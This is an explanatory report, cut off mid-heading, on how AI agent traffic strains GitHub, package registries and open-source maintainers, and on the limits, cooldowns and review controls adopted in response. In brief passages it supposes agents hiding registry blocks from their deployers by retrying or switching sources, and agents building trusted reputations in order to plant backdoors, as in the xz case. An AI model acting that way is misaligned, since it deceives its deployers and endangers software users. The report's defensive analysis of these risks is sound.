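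Token buckets work poorly here because anonymous visitors have no account or key. A site can give each internet address its own bucket, but a crawler using 5,000 addresses can still send 5,000 requests a second, at one per address. A stricter limit would also block students at a university where thousands share a few addresses. In June, GitHub's staff instead blocked requests that matched the traffic's pattern, which worked but took two hours.

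### More capacity or less use

GitHub has responded mainly by adding capacity. By August 2026 it had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage, and had filled its existing data centres with as much hardware as their power supply allowed. It was also moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which carried 12% of the platform's load in May and about 58% in August. By the autumn the additions had reached 4 million cores and 160 petabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

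GitHub is also redesigning how it stores code. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system that lets thousands of agents push to one project at once. Writes will no longer have to wait for all five copies of a project. Smith explains that the parts of the system have to agree only on the last step, when a branch (a named line of work) moves to its new version. Internal tests showed up to 35 times as many writes a second. No rate limit could have produced that gain, and the redesign also removes a delay for human programmers.

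GitHub has good commercial reasons to prefer growth. Much of the new traffic is work that its customers want done, some of it by agents that GitHub sells. Customers who hit a strict limit may also switch to another host. Cursor launched a rival code host on the day of the August outage, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 noted in *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026). But leaving is not easy, and Cursor's own cloud agents were disrupted for about six hours that day because they depended on GitHub.

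But extra cores help only if they relieve the overloaded component. On 17 August that component was a sidecar with the wrong scaling policy, and millions of processors elsewhere could not take over its work. New capacity also takes months to install, while a retry storm can multiply traffic in seconds. In each of August's three capacity failures, GitHub's engineers had to slow or block incoming requests as part of the recovery. On 6 August they also had to raise internal limits that were slowing the processing of the backlog, so a throttle that helps early in an outage can prolong it later.

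Limits on each user would not have been enough either. GitHub has 225 million users, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*, so a limit of one request a minute per user would still allow 3.75 million requests a second. Operators rely on most users being idle most of the time, and agents make that less likely. A limit on total traffic has to respond to the condition of the system, as load shedding does, and it works best alongside token buckets that keep one customer from using up everyone else's share.

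GitHub was right to build capacity for ordinary growth, since turning away useful work indefinitely would have harmed its customers more than an occasional outage. It was slower to automate the controls that protect a full system, and the August record suggests that these controls were needed more urgently. Neither investment gives project maintainers more time to read what agents submit, so GitHub has also introduced limits on pull requests.

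## Limits on package registries

A publisher releases a package of reusable code by uploading it to a registry, which checks and lists it. Programs called installers then download the package together with the other packages it needs. One application can depend on hundreds of packages. The largest registries include npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java.

Hardly anyone who downloads a package pays for it. GitHub runs npm, Microsoft runs NuGet, and Sonatype, a software security company, runs Maven Central. Non-profits such as the Python Software Foundation run many of the others on grants, donated computing and volunteers' time. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, forecasts that the registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, over a billion an hour, at a cost of millions of dollars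 a year. Even if the total were $100 million, each download would cost about a thousandth of a cent, so users have no reason to notice how many they make.

Much of a registry's work is on the publishing side, where staff remove malware, settle naming disputes and help publishers who have lost their accounts. PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025, about 356 a day. In 2026 it has been adding nearly 900 a day.

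On 23 September 2025, eight organisations, including the bodies behind PyPI, Maven Central and the Open VSX Registry, published a joint statement, which Harris (2025) reprints in *Open infrastructure is not free*. They warned that a few organisations were paying for infrastructure that large companies used heavily without contributing. Their proposals included funding in proportion to use and tiered access that stays free for individuals. Several registries have since introduced limits, and the registries have formed a working group on funding.

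### Agents and older automation

The joint statement puts most of the blame on automation that predates AI agents. Build systems, which compile and test a project after each change, often start on an empty machine and download every dependency again. Security scanners fetch packages to look for known flaws. The statement says that AI is adding an "explosion" of wasteful use, but gives no figures that separate AI's share from that of the older automation.

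Sonatype's data suggest that heavy use by a few was normal before coding agents were common. Around 2024, Sonatype found that 1% of internet addresses used 83% of Maven Central's bandwidth. In February 2026, less than 1% of addresses accounted for 82% of demand, according to an article in The Register quoted in *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (Pam, 2026). These figures don't rule out a large increase in agent traffic, because many agents run in the same cloud data centres as build systems.

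A registry usually can't tell whether a download comes from an agent or a programmer. An agent that tests its work starts the same build as a programmer would, only more often. Suppose a project has 400 dependencies and a deployer runs 20 agents, each of which tests its changes in 30 fresh environments a day. Without a cache, the agents make 240,000 downloads a day. If they share a cache, the registry receives 400 requests on the first day and afterwards only requests for new versions.

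The rise in new Python packages may be better evidence of AI's effect, since writing a package used to take a person some time. OpenSSF says AI is speeding up the production and use of open-source code. But the count includes spam and malware, and OpenSSF doesn't estimate how many of the new packages agents wrote.

### Limits on downloads

Maven Central has begun refusing downloads from its heaviest users with a 429 response. *Sonatype's 429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* explains that the limit applies to all traffic that appears to come from one organisation, network or provider, so a build may fail because of traffic from other builds. Sonatype started with the top few per cent of users and plans to lower the thresholds over time.

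The first blocks are short. If the heavy use continues, they become more frequent and longer, up to 30 days. Reaching that maximum takes many days or weeks of repeated overuse. Sonatype may permanently block anyone who tries to evade the limits.

Short blocks are meant as a warning, but people often miss them. Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, said in a public discussion with Kotlin developers that JetBrains, which makes the Kotlin programming language, had been blocked 12 times before anyone there contacted Sonatype. The blocks had lengthened from one hour to more than 14. Fox said that most organisations ignore the blocks until they last ten hours or more, and that the blocks then seem sudden to them.

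The warning goes to a program, so people can miss it. A build fails, someone runs it again later, and it works. Sonatype usually can't contact the people responsible because it knows only an IP address. When it last published the figure, about three quarters of its traffic came from customers of large cloud companies. Knight Capital's 97 emails were ignored, but they did go to people. Agents could hide the problem for even longer by retrying or finding another source for the package without telling their deployer.

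Blocks can also affect people they weren't meant for, since many users may share an address. CircleCI's *Investigating — Build failures for jobs pulling dependencies from Maven Central* reports that customers of CircleCI, which runs builds for other companies, began receiving 429 responses. Sonatype exempted CircleCI's dedicated addresses and temporarily stopped blocking new addresses automatically.

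Sonatype's main advice is to install a repository manager, a server inside an organisation that keeps copies of packages. Sonatype sells one, so it has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound and there is a free edition. The effect of the limits is less clear. Sonatype announced around 2024 that it would start throttling the heaviest users, and use was still about as concentrated in early 2026. Total traffic might have grown faster without the limits, but Sonatype has not published a comparison that would settle this.

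The Open VSX Registry for code-editor extensions is replacing a single limit for everyone with several tiers. If 5% of programmers each equalled twenty ordinary users, the Eclipse Foundation's estimate for someone directing dozens of agents, they would produce just over half of all traffic:

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

With one limit for everyone, the foundation would have to either turn away much of this work or handle it for free. Tiers let it keep a free allowance that ordinary users never reach and make separate arrangements with heavy users. It measured traffic before adjusting any limits. It has also launched a paid service with guaranteed reliability for commercial users.

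Open VSX can collect that money more easily than Maven Central can. Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity all rely on it for extensions, so the foundation can negotiate with a few known companies instead of tracing thousands of addresses. These companies also build the software that sends the requests, so they can add a cache for all their users at once.

### Limits on publishing

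Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* sets monthly upload thresholds for each organisation at the 90th percentile of recent activity, which is 1,167 files, 78 MB or 7 releases. Sonatype focused on the heaviest publishers because 10% of namespaces (the name prefixes under which publishers file their packages) accounted for more than 88% of files in 90 days.

Sonatype says this leaves roughly 90% of projects unaffected, but an organisation needs to exceed only one of the three thresholds to be limited. If each threshold catches 10% of publishers, the limits could affect anywhere from 10% of them, if the same publishers exceed all three, to 30%, if no publisher exceeds more than one. A Kotlin developer asked Fox about the overlap, but Fox did not give a figure in the discussion.

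Exceeding a threshold starts a 30-day grace period. For example, an organisation that publishes its 1,168th file of the month on 10 November can keep publishing until 10 December. If it has already exceeded the December threshold by then, Maven Central refuses further releases that would keep it over the limit. Existing packages stay available, and the organisation gets a new grace period after two consecutive months below the limits.

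An urgent security fix counts in full towards the limits. The grace period will usually let it through, but a publisher whose grace period has run out has to ask Sonatype for help, preferably in advance. An exemption for security fixes would be harder to apply than the FIA's rule that a throttle should never reject a cancellation. An exchange can recognise a cancellation automatically, but a registry would have to take the publisher's word that a release was a security fix.

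#### Kotlin's file counts

Kotlin Multiplatform lets programmers write code once and use it on phones, in web browsers and on servers. A library typically publishes a separate package for each platform, and there are about 15 popular ones. Each package comes with documentation, source code, signatures and checksums (short codes for verifying that a file is intact). One developer in the discussion with Fox estimated the files in a release of his library, Apollo Kotlin:

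15 modules × 14 platforms × 50 files ≈ 10,000 files

That is about nine times the monthly threshold. Another library, Maryk, had 14,310 files in a single release of 102 MB. In July 2026, Fox compared a month's activity by Kotlin Multiplatform publishers with activity across Maven Central:

| 90th percentile over 30 days | All publishers | Kotlin Multiplatform |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,128 | 5,990 |
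| Releases | 7 | 11 |
| Total size | 0.1 GB | 0.3 GB |

Kotlin projects did not release much more often than others, but their tools packaged each release into many more files. Fox later calculated that they made up about 22% of the namespaces active over 12 months but 93% of the artifacts published. The file limit was meant to identify commercial-scale publishing, but it mostly identified projects packaged this way.

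Maven Central's own rules added to the count. It still required two old types of checksum. It also required a documentation archive with every package, so some developers uploaded empty ones. Fox agreed that making people create an empty archive was "stupid". He admitted he had not expected nearly every Kotlin Multiplatform project to be affected, and that Sonatype should have raised limits for known open-source projects before sending the first notices.

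Sonatype had begun showing those notices on 16 June and planned to enforce the limits from 11 August. After the complaints, Sonatype's *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026) moved the date to 1 October. The company then raised the limits for Kotlin projects in bulk and worked through the backlog of individual requests. By late autumn, Fox said he knew of no open-source project that still needed an adjustment. He added that anyone still seeing warnings had probably been flagged as commercial, perhaps by mistake.

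The pressure did reduce waste. A change to a popular publishing tool cut the number of files by about 60%. The maintainer of TestBalloon had released eight versions of everything to suit different Kotlin compilers, and combining them cut the number of files from 52,470 to 2,332. JetBrains is preparing a format that puts all platforms in one archive, which it says makes publications roughly 10–20 times smaller. The company planned an experimental release for the first half of December 2026. No one had much reason to do this work while uploads were unlimited, but part of it had to be done by unpaid maintainers who had not chosen the tools' defaults.

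Some projects prefer to leave Maven Central. Codename One, an open-source project with 19,962 files against a guideline of 1,000, is moving to storage it pays for itself. This reduces the load on Maven Central, but programmers will have to fetch packages from one more place.

A threshold on releases might also restrain an agent that publishes after every change. The maintainer of Kore, a one-person Kotlin project, already publishes a release automatically for each test version of Minecraft. In one week he published up to 14 releases, each with about 1,200 files. This did not require an agent, but agents will make such a routine easier to set up.

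#### Who has to pay

Sonatype sells a subscription, Maven Central Publisher Pro, as the alternative to its limits. In July it stopped using those limits as its main basis for pricing, because a large file count is a poor measure of commercial value. Under Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026), from 1 October a publisher needs the subscription for any package that supports a commercial product or service, however little it publishes. A company that uploads one small library a year for connecting to its paid service therefore has to subscribe.

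Sonatype decides which packages are commercial, and its terms let it decide how much free publishing is reasonable. An open-source licence isn't enough to make a package non-commercial, because some companies put one on software that is useless without their paid product. Sonatype has carried much of the cost of a free service for years, and it is fair to charge companies that profit from it. But every package Sonatype classifies as commercial is a potential sale, so publishers have good reason to want precise criteria and someone else to hear appeals.

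PyPI uses a simpler rule based on account type, which it can apply without judging what a package is for. According to PyPI's *Higher limits for organization projects* (2026), projects that belong to an organisation account have been able to upload larger files and use more storage than personal projects since October 2026. Personal projects have a limit of 100 MB per file.

### Closing old releases and delaying new ones

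Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, as *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* explains. A release can contain several files, for example for different versions of Python, and publishers used to be able to add files years later. Someone who stole a publisher's credentials could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI knows of no case of this happening.

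Before making the change, PyPI's staff measured whom it would affect. The main legitimate reason for late uploads was to support a new version of Python. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 (about 0.4%) had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects can publish a new version instead. Sonatype had also studied its users' activity, but only in overall percentiles, which hid the effect on Kotlin developers.

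A cooldown applies at installation. It makes the installer skip any version that has been public for less than a set time, often three or seven days. Between September 2025 and February 2026, most major installers for JavaScript and Python added such a setting, according to a list by Willison. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for its update tool, Dependabot.

Automatic updates have made it more useful to wait before installing a new version. A programmer who updates packages once a month will usually avoid a malicious version that is available for only six hours, but a program that checks constantly may install it within minutes.

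### The npm worm of 2025

In September 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm by itself. It stole credentials from people who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those people's own packages. The CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 15 September. By 23 September the malware had compromised more than 500 packages, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

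A second wave began on 24 November. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) puts the first compromise at 03:16 GMT. The malware reached packages from the software company PostHog about 55 minutes later, and packages from another company, Postman, roughly an hour after that. ilert's *Postmortem Library* gives the period in which PostHog's infected packages were available, and Chehab does so for Postman's in *Root Cause Analysis*. The table compares these times with a three-day cooldown, and includes a separate attack from September 2025 in which someone hijacked the popular packages chalk and debug:

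| Event | Duration | Share of a three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions of chalk and debug available | about 2 hours | 3% |
| Infected PostHog packages available | 5 hours 19 minutes | 7% |
| Infected Postman packages available | about 6 hours | 8% |
| First to last known infected release on 24 November | about 14 hours 45 minutes | 20% |

The end time in the last row comes from Datadog, which estimates that the second wave exposed the data of at least 500 GitHub users. People responded within hours, which is fast for an organisation but slow compared with a worm that could reach a new company in an hour. Anyone whose installer waited three days would have avoided the attacks in all four rows, provided that the registry had removed the last infected versions by then.

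These cases may make cooldowns look better than they are, because an attack that nobody has noticed can't appear in the table. Wider reviews have the same problem. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week (recounted in Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents and says that waiting could have filtered out most of them. It also says that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor or a maintainer who sabotages a package.

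With a self-spreading attack, waiting also protects people who don't wait. Let R be the average number of other publishers that each infected publisher infects before someone removes the malware, and let w be the share of publishers whose installers wait long enough. The worm dies out if

R × (1 − w) < 1

which means that w has to exceed 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, the outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of publishers wait. With 70% waiting, each infection leads to only 0.9 new ones on average. This is the arithmetic of vaccination, and it assumes that those who wait are spread evenly among publishers. A few very popular packages whose owners don't wait could still keep a worm going. No one has measured R for Shai-Hulud, so the value of 3 is only an illustration.

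Akamai reports that a new variant appeared in May 2026. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. That was 5% more than the year before, a modest rise given OpenSSF's warning that AI helps attackers produce malware faster. The count doesn't measure how much harm each package did.

### If everyone waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns work only because other people install new versions first and get hacked. If everyone waited three days, nobody would find the malware until the third day, and then everyone would install it together.

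Woodruff replied in a forum thread about the essay. He accepts that waiting is a form of free-riding, but says it relies on the work of security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. He says scanning companies detected the 2026 attacks on the Python package LiteLLM and the security tool Trivy, and that the discovery didn't depend on the attacks' victims.

Woodruff's reply answers most of the objection. Scanners download a new version as soon as it appears, regardless of when other people install it. Similarly, IEX's speed bump works only because the exchange's own system isn't delayed.

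The objection still holds for malware that scanners miss. Datadog notes that tools like its own recognise a malicious package only if someone has written a rule for the signs it contains. Suppose scanners find 80 of 100 malicious releases within three days, and people discover the other 20 only after the code has harmed someone. A universal three-day cooldown would prevent the harm from the 80 but only postpone the harm from the other 20, which more people might then install on the same day.

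The essay itself proposes that publishers upload each new version to a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it for a few days before the public could install it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. The delay would also give the real maintainers time to notice a release they had not made.

A queue would protect people who never set up a cooldown or who bypass one by accident. According to the essay, a programmer who runs a single install command outside a project's settings gets no protection from the cooldown. Agents may do this often, since they work in fresh environments and install whatever seems to solve the problem. A deployer who relies on cooldowns therefore has to set them in every environment, or in a repository manager that all the agents must use.

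In November 2026, NuGet introduced staged publishing, which lets a publisher upload a package privately, check it and then approve its release (Douglas, 2026, *Introducing staged publishing on NuGet.org*). This adds a pause before release, but the publisher decides when it ends. It can stop an attacker only if the stolen credentials don't also allow approval.

Sonatype argues against relying on cooldowns in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*. It recommends short waits where they reduce obvious exposure, combined with a "repository firewall" that holds back only suspicious releases. Sonatype sells such a firewall. Selective delay would be less disruptive than delaying every release, but it depends on the same scanners to decide what is suspicious, so it offers less protection when those scanners need more time.

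### Urgent fixes

Sometimes a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Waiting three days to install it then leaves a system vulnerable for three more days, as Willison points out. Someone who always waits avoids some malicious releases but stays exposed longer to ordinary bugs, which are far more common than hijacked packages.

GitHub therefore exempts security updates from Dependabot's default wait. Those updates start from an entry in a database of known flaws, so an attacker can't get round the wait just by calling a malicious release a security fix. The exemption doesn't help when a maintainer fixes a flaw without reporting it, because the release then looks like any other. Some installers also let users exempt packages they trust. This is convenient, but even widely trusted packages can be compromised, as chalk and debug were after someone stole a maintainer's credentials.

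A compulsory queue at the registry would make these mistakes more harmful. A company that learns of an urgent fix can override its own cooldown, but it would have to wait for the registry to release a fix held in a queue. Debian's security team can speed up such cases, and the essay suggests that registries could charge commercial publishers for faster review. Someone would still have to read and decide on each request, and registries now receive hundreds of new packages a day.

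## Queues that end with a human reviewer

The maintainers of an open-source project decide what goes into it. They have to judge whether each submitted change is correct, whether anyone needs it and whether they can look after it for years. The code host only has to store submissions, so adding servers lets it accept more of them. In the queue formula, 1 / (μ − λ), extra servers allow a higher arrival rate (λ) but don't raise the rate at which maintainers clear submissions (μ).

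Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, was short of both machines and reviewers in the autumn of 2026, according to a maintainer's account in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). On some days, pull requests waited more than seven hours for their automated tests to start. The project moved the tests to contributors' own copies of the code, so that the tests used the contributors' allowance of machine time, and the wait fell to minutes. But the queue for human review grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October. It was still growing in December, despite a cap on each contributor and several other changes.

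### Pull requests from strangers

GitHub's figure for September 2026 is 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's draft. It covers only agents that GitHub can detect, and the company calls it a floor, as Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. But GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, as EconoTimes points out, and reviewers on those projects are usually paid colleagues of whoever set the agent to work.

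The share that reaches volunteers may be much lower than GitHub's 40%. The research group Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, but many agents leave no visible sign, and GitHub receives so many pull requests that the sample may cover only a few minutes of one day.

Most pull requests involving agents are good enough to merge. In September, projects merged about 90% of them within two weeks, compared with 86% of other pull requests. These figures come from GitHub, as reported in Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article that its publisher labels as AI-generated.

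The figures don't distinguish agents used by a project's own team from agents used by outsiders, and the complaints come mainly from projects that accept code from outsiders.

Creating a pull request used to take enough effort to show that the contributor was serious. Lamb writes that anyone who had learned the project and its programming language deserved a proper review. In September 2026, one account opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours. Some accounts had opened more than 500 across GitHub. Reviewing a pull request now often takes more attention than the contributor gave it, though Lamb thinks most of these contributors mean well.

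### GitHub's controls

In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones. A project can instead allow only collaborators, the people with permission to change its code directly, to open pull requests. Everyone else can still read and comment on them.

In June, GitHub added a less drastic control that caps how many pull requests each outside contributor can have open in a project at once. Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*).

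If the cap is three, as at DataFusion, a contributor with three open pull requests has to close one, or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one, before opening a fourth. Pull requests that an agent opens on someone's behalf count towards that person's cap. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which exempts them from the cap without letting them change the code directly. Drafts don't count, so a contributor can prepare ten changes and choose which three to submit for review.

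The cap limits how many pull requests are open, not how many arrive in a day. By Little's law, the most that one contributor can submit over time is

cap ÷ average time a pull request stays open

A cap of three open pull requests lets a contributor submit one every ten days if each stays open for a month, or 12 a day if maintainers close each in six hours. The cap therefore usefully tightens by itself when reviewers fall behind, but it barely restrains someone whose junk they reject quickly. Maintainers still need to be able to block repeat offenders.

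GitHub has published little evidence on how well the cap works. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like it, including one from the AI project AutoGPT who says it has made the team want to review pull requests again. That matters when reviewers are volunteers, but GitHub chose the testimonials and gives no figures for queues before and after the cap. DataFusion's queue kept growing under its cap, though it might have grown faster without one.

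A cap on each person's open pull requests also doesn't limit the total, because the number of contributors can grow. The number of accounts opening their first pull request to DataFusion each month more than tripled between June and October. With a cap of three, 100 outside contributors can have 300 pull requests open, and 300 contributors can have 900.

The best data on rejected pull requests suggest that this is a serious weakness. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, from 1,074 authors in 76 projects. The median author had sent one. At Click, a Python tool, 256 people sent 291 of them, so a cap of three per person would have stopped very few.

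Per-project caps on open pull requests work better against accounts that send dozens to one project than against accounts that spread them across many. With a cap of three per project, an account can still have 60 pull requests open across 20 projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

### What newcomers lose

About 98% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers closed about nine in ten of these, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. The high rate is unsurprising because the study includes only submissions that maintainers had already judged to be bad. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in another 117 the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. They also closed or flagged 82 because of the submitter's profile, for example because the account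 was new. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample and most of the unexplained closures, so the figures don't describe open source in general.

Only 4% of the authors protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that maintainers were not rejecting many genuine contributors by mistake. But a beginner whose first contribution is rejected within an afternoon without explanation may well leave instead of arguing.

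*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) looked for a wider effect by comparing 294 widely used projects with a statistical forecast based on their history. Pull requests rose after 2025 and the share that projects merged fell, most sharply for one-time contributors. This could mean that they were sending worse work, that tired reviewers had become less patient with strangers, or both. The study also surveyed 229 people about remedies and warns that measures meant to keep a project open can gradually close it.

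Since 28 October, according to Pipeline Mag, maintainers have been able to automatically exempt contributors whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough work merged into the project. Newcomers can still submit up to the cap. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a manageable queue, and much fairer than closing pull requests because an account is new.

### Reports of security flaws

curl, a tool for transferring data that is part of a vast amount of other software, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended these payments at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he explained that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. The team had gone from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading at least twenty. Stenberg hoped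 that fewer people would send careless reports if there was no money in it.

According to Pipeline Mag, he was calling AI-assisted reports "really good" by April. Ending the payments may have discouraged some people from submitting careless reports, but AI models were also improving quickly, so the change in quality doesn't show that the decision worked.

Better reports can mean more work. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month, each takes an hour to assess, and each real flaw takes another ten hours to fix:

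| Share of reports that are real | Assessing | Fixing | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 50% | 20 hours | 100 hours | 120 hours |

The project's users are better off in the second case if someone has the 120 hours. A junk filter would save at most 10 of those hours.

The US National Vulnerability Database has a similar problem with flaws that are already public. Its analysts add details such as a flaw's severity and the products it affects, and companies use these to decide what to repair first. The database fell far behind in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that runs it, said in April 2026 that its staff had analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

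NIST therefore stopped trying to analyse everything. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in other critical software. It moved most of the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". This was sensible load shedding, as on an overloaded server, but a shorter official queue no longer shows that analysts have caught up.

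### When fixes arrive too late

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers using AI would find the flaws before website operators could fix them, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites.

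SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there was no sign of mass attacks. Even so, a leak meant that website operators had to choose between staying exposed and restricting their own services.

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the software's developers in private and publish the details after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center usually allows 45. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise ignore the report. Keeping the flaw secret is useful only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime.

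Suppose the chance that someone else finds it is the same every day, and that this takes T days on average. The probability that it happens within 90 days is

1 − e^(−90/T)

The probability is about 5% if T is five years, and about 78% if AI tools reduce T to 60 days. Both values of T are invented, but they show why a period that was safe when few people could find such flaws may be too long now.

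Shorter deadlines would make more flaws public before they are fixed, because developers already struggle to meet the current ones. Suppose a company's agents find 100 real flaws in one project and report them all on the same day. A maintainer who has ten hours a week for security, and needs ten hours for each fix, can repair about 13 before a 90-day deadline. The other 87 would become public without a fix. With a 45-day deadline, about 94 would.

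No single deadline suits both cases. A deadline is still useful against developers who don't respond, but anyone who finds flaws in bulk should report the most dangerous first, include a tested fix with each and agree on a pace the maintainer can manage. Others may find the less serious flaws while those reports are held back, but that risk is probably smaller than the risk of publishing dozens of unrepaired flaws at once. If there are signs of a leak or an attack, the developers need to release a fix or a temporary workaround immediately, whatever the deadline.

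#### Patching projects that nobody maintains

Some projects have no one left to receive a report of a flaw, although thousands of applications still depend on them. Sonatype's *Request for Comments* (2026) proposes a way to repair such packages on Maven Central. It argues that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, because AI can find them faster than people can check, repair and disclose them.

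Anyone can already publish a repaired copy of an open-source package under a new name, but every application that uses the old name then has to switch, and one that ends up with both copies may break. Under the draft policy, an organisation that Sonatype has approved in advance could publish an emergency fix under the original name once Sonatype has reproduced and checked it. If version 1.2.3 has the flaw, the repaired version would be 1.2.3.1-care, which leaves 1.2.4 free in case the maintainer returns. The fix could not add features, and the original maintainer would keep control of the project.

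The policy would save users time but still require expert review, since someone has to write each fix and Sonatype has to validate it. It would also make the approved organisations attractive targets. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in the Shai-Hulud attacks came from accounts people already trusted. Publishing under someone else's name therefore needs at least as much checking as an ordinary release, even in an emergency.

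### Deposits and reputation

A cap makes contributors choose among their own submissions. A refundable deposit would make them consider whether a submission is worth sending at all. Suppose a reporter pays a deposit D, gets it back if the report is real and loses it otherwise. If an accepted report is worth B to the reporter, in money or reputation, and p is the chance that it is real, sending it pays off only when

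p > D / (B + D)

Without a deposit, almost any report is worth sending, because an agent can write one for next to nothing. With a $20 deposit and a benefit of $100, a report is worth sending only if its chance of success is at least 17%. If the benefit is $1,000, the required chance falls to 2% with the same deposit, so large rewards would need large deposits.

Deposits would probably reduce junk reports, but $20 is a much greater burden for a student in a poor country than for a company. A project that kept the lost deposits would also profit from rejecting reports, so the money should go elsewhere. And deposits wouldn't reduce a flood of correct reports, because the senders would all get their money back.

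Reputation takes less effort to use, because a maintainer can check someone's history in seconds. A maintainer can reasonably use it to decide whose work to read first, but it is a poor reason to read that work less carefully. Chiang's other example is xz, a widely used compression tool. A contributor spent about two years earning its maintainers' trust before adding a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. An agent could build a record of small, useful fixes much faster and on many projects at once.

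### AI reviewers

Of these remedies, only AI reviewers let a project process submissions faster. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how the software company Vercel uses them on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Teams of agents now sort the submissions, reproduce reported bugs, and write and review fixes, and a person decides whether to merge the fixes. Other projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the code.

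A reviewer who still examines every change properly remains the bottleneck, though each change may take less time. If the reviewer simply accepts the agent's verdict, the queue moves much faster but the project loses its human review. Lamb says that maintainers increasingly approve changes apparently because a coding agent did, and that this is lowering the quality of the code.

An AI reviewer is also likely to miss some of the mistakes that an AI author misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the author's, two bad changes get through. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 get through. Using a model from a different company may help, but models trained on similar material can still share misunderstandings.

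According to Lamb, AI-generated code often works but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of its cause. A reviewer that sees only the code and the author's explanation may miss these faults. For example, several people sent DataFusion separate patches for special cases of one kind of query, and each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began designing a general solution, which required someone to look beyond the individual patches.

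AI reviewers are safer when they check things a person can easily verify, such as whether the code builds, whether it duplicates another pull request and whether the author tested it. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers cited one of these faults when closing at most about 10% of the pull requests, though some of those closed without explanation may have had the same faults. These checks also apply to a newcomer's work in the same way as to anyone else's.

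AI reviewers could also send back changes that are needlessly hard to read. One pull request to DataFusion began with more than 1,200 changed lines. After Lamb asked for a version that made the change in behaviour easy to see, the author cut it to 191. An AI reviewer could make such requests before a maintainer looks at the code, so the maintainer would have less to read.

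## Stopping many agents at once

A limit on a single agent works when the harm comes from that agent doing too much. It can fail when agents divide a task among themselves, because each causes only a small part of the harm. It can also fail when thousands of agents that have never communicated make the same choice at once. In either case, someone may have to stop all of them quickly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

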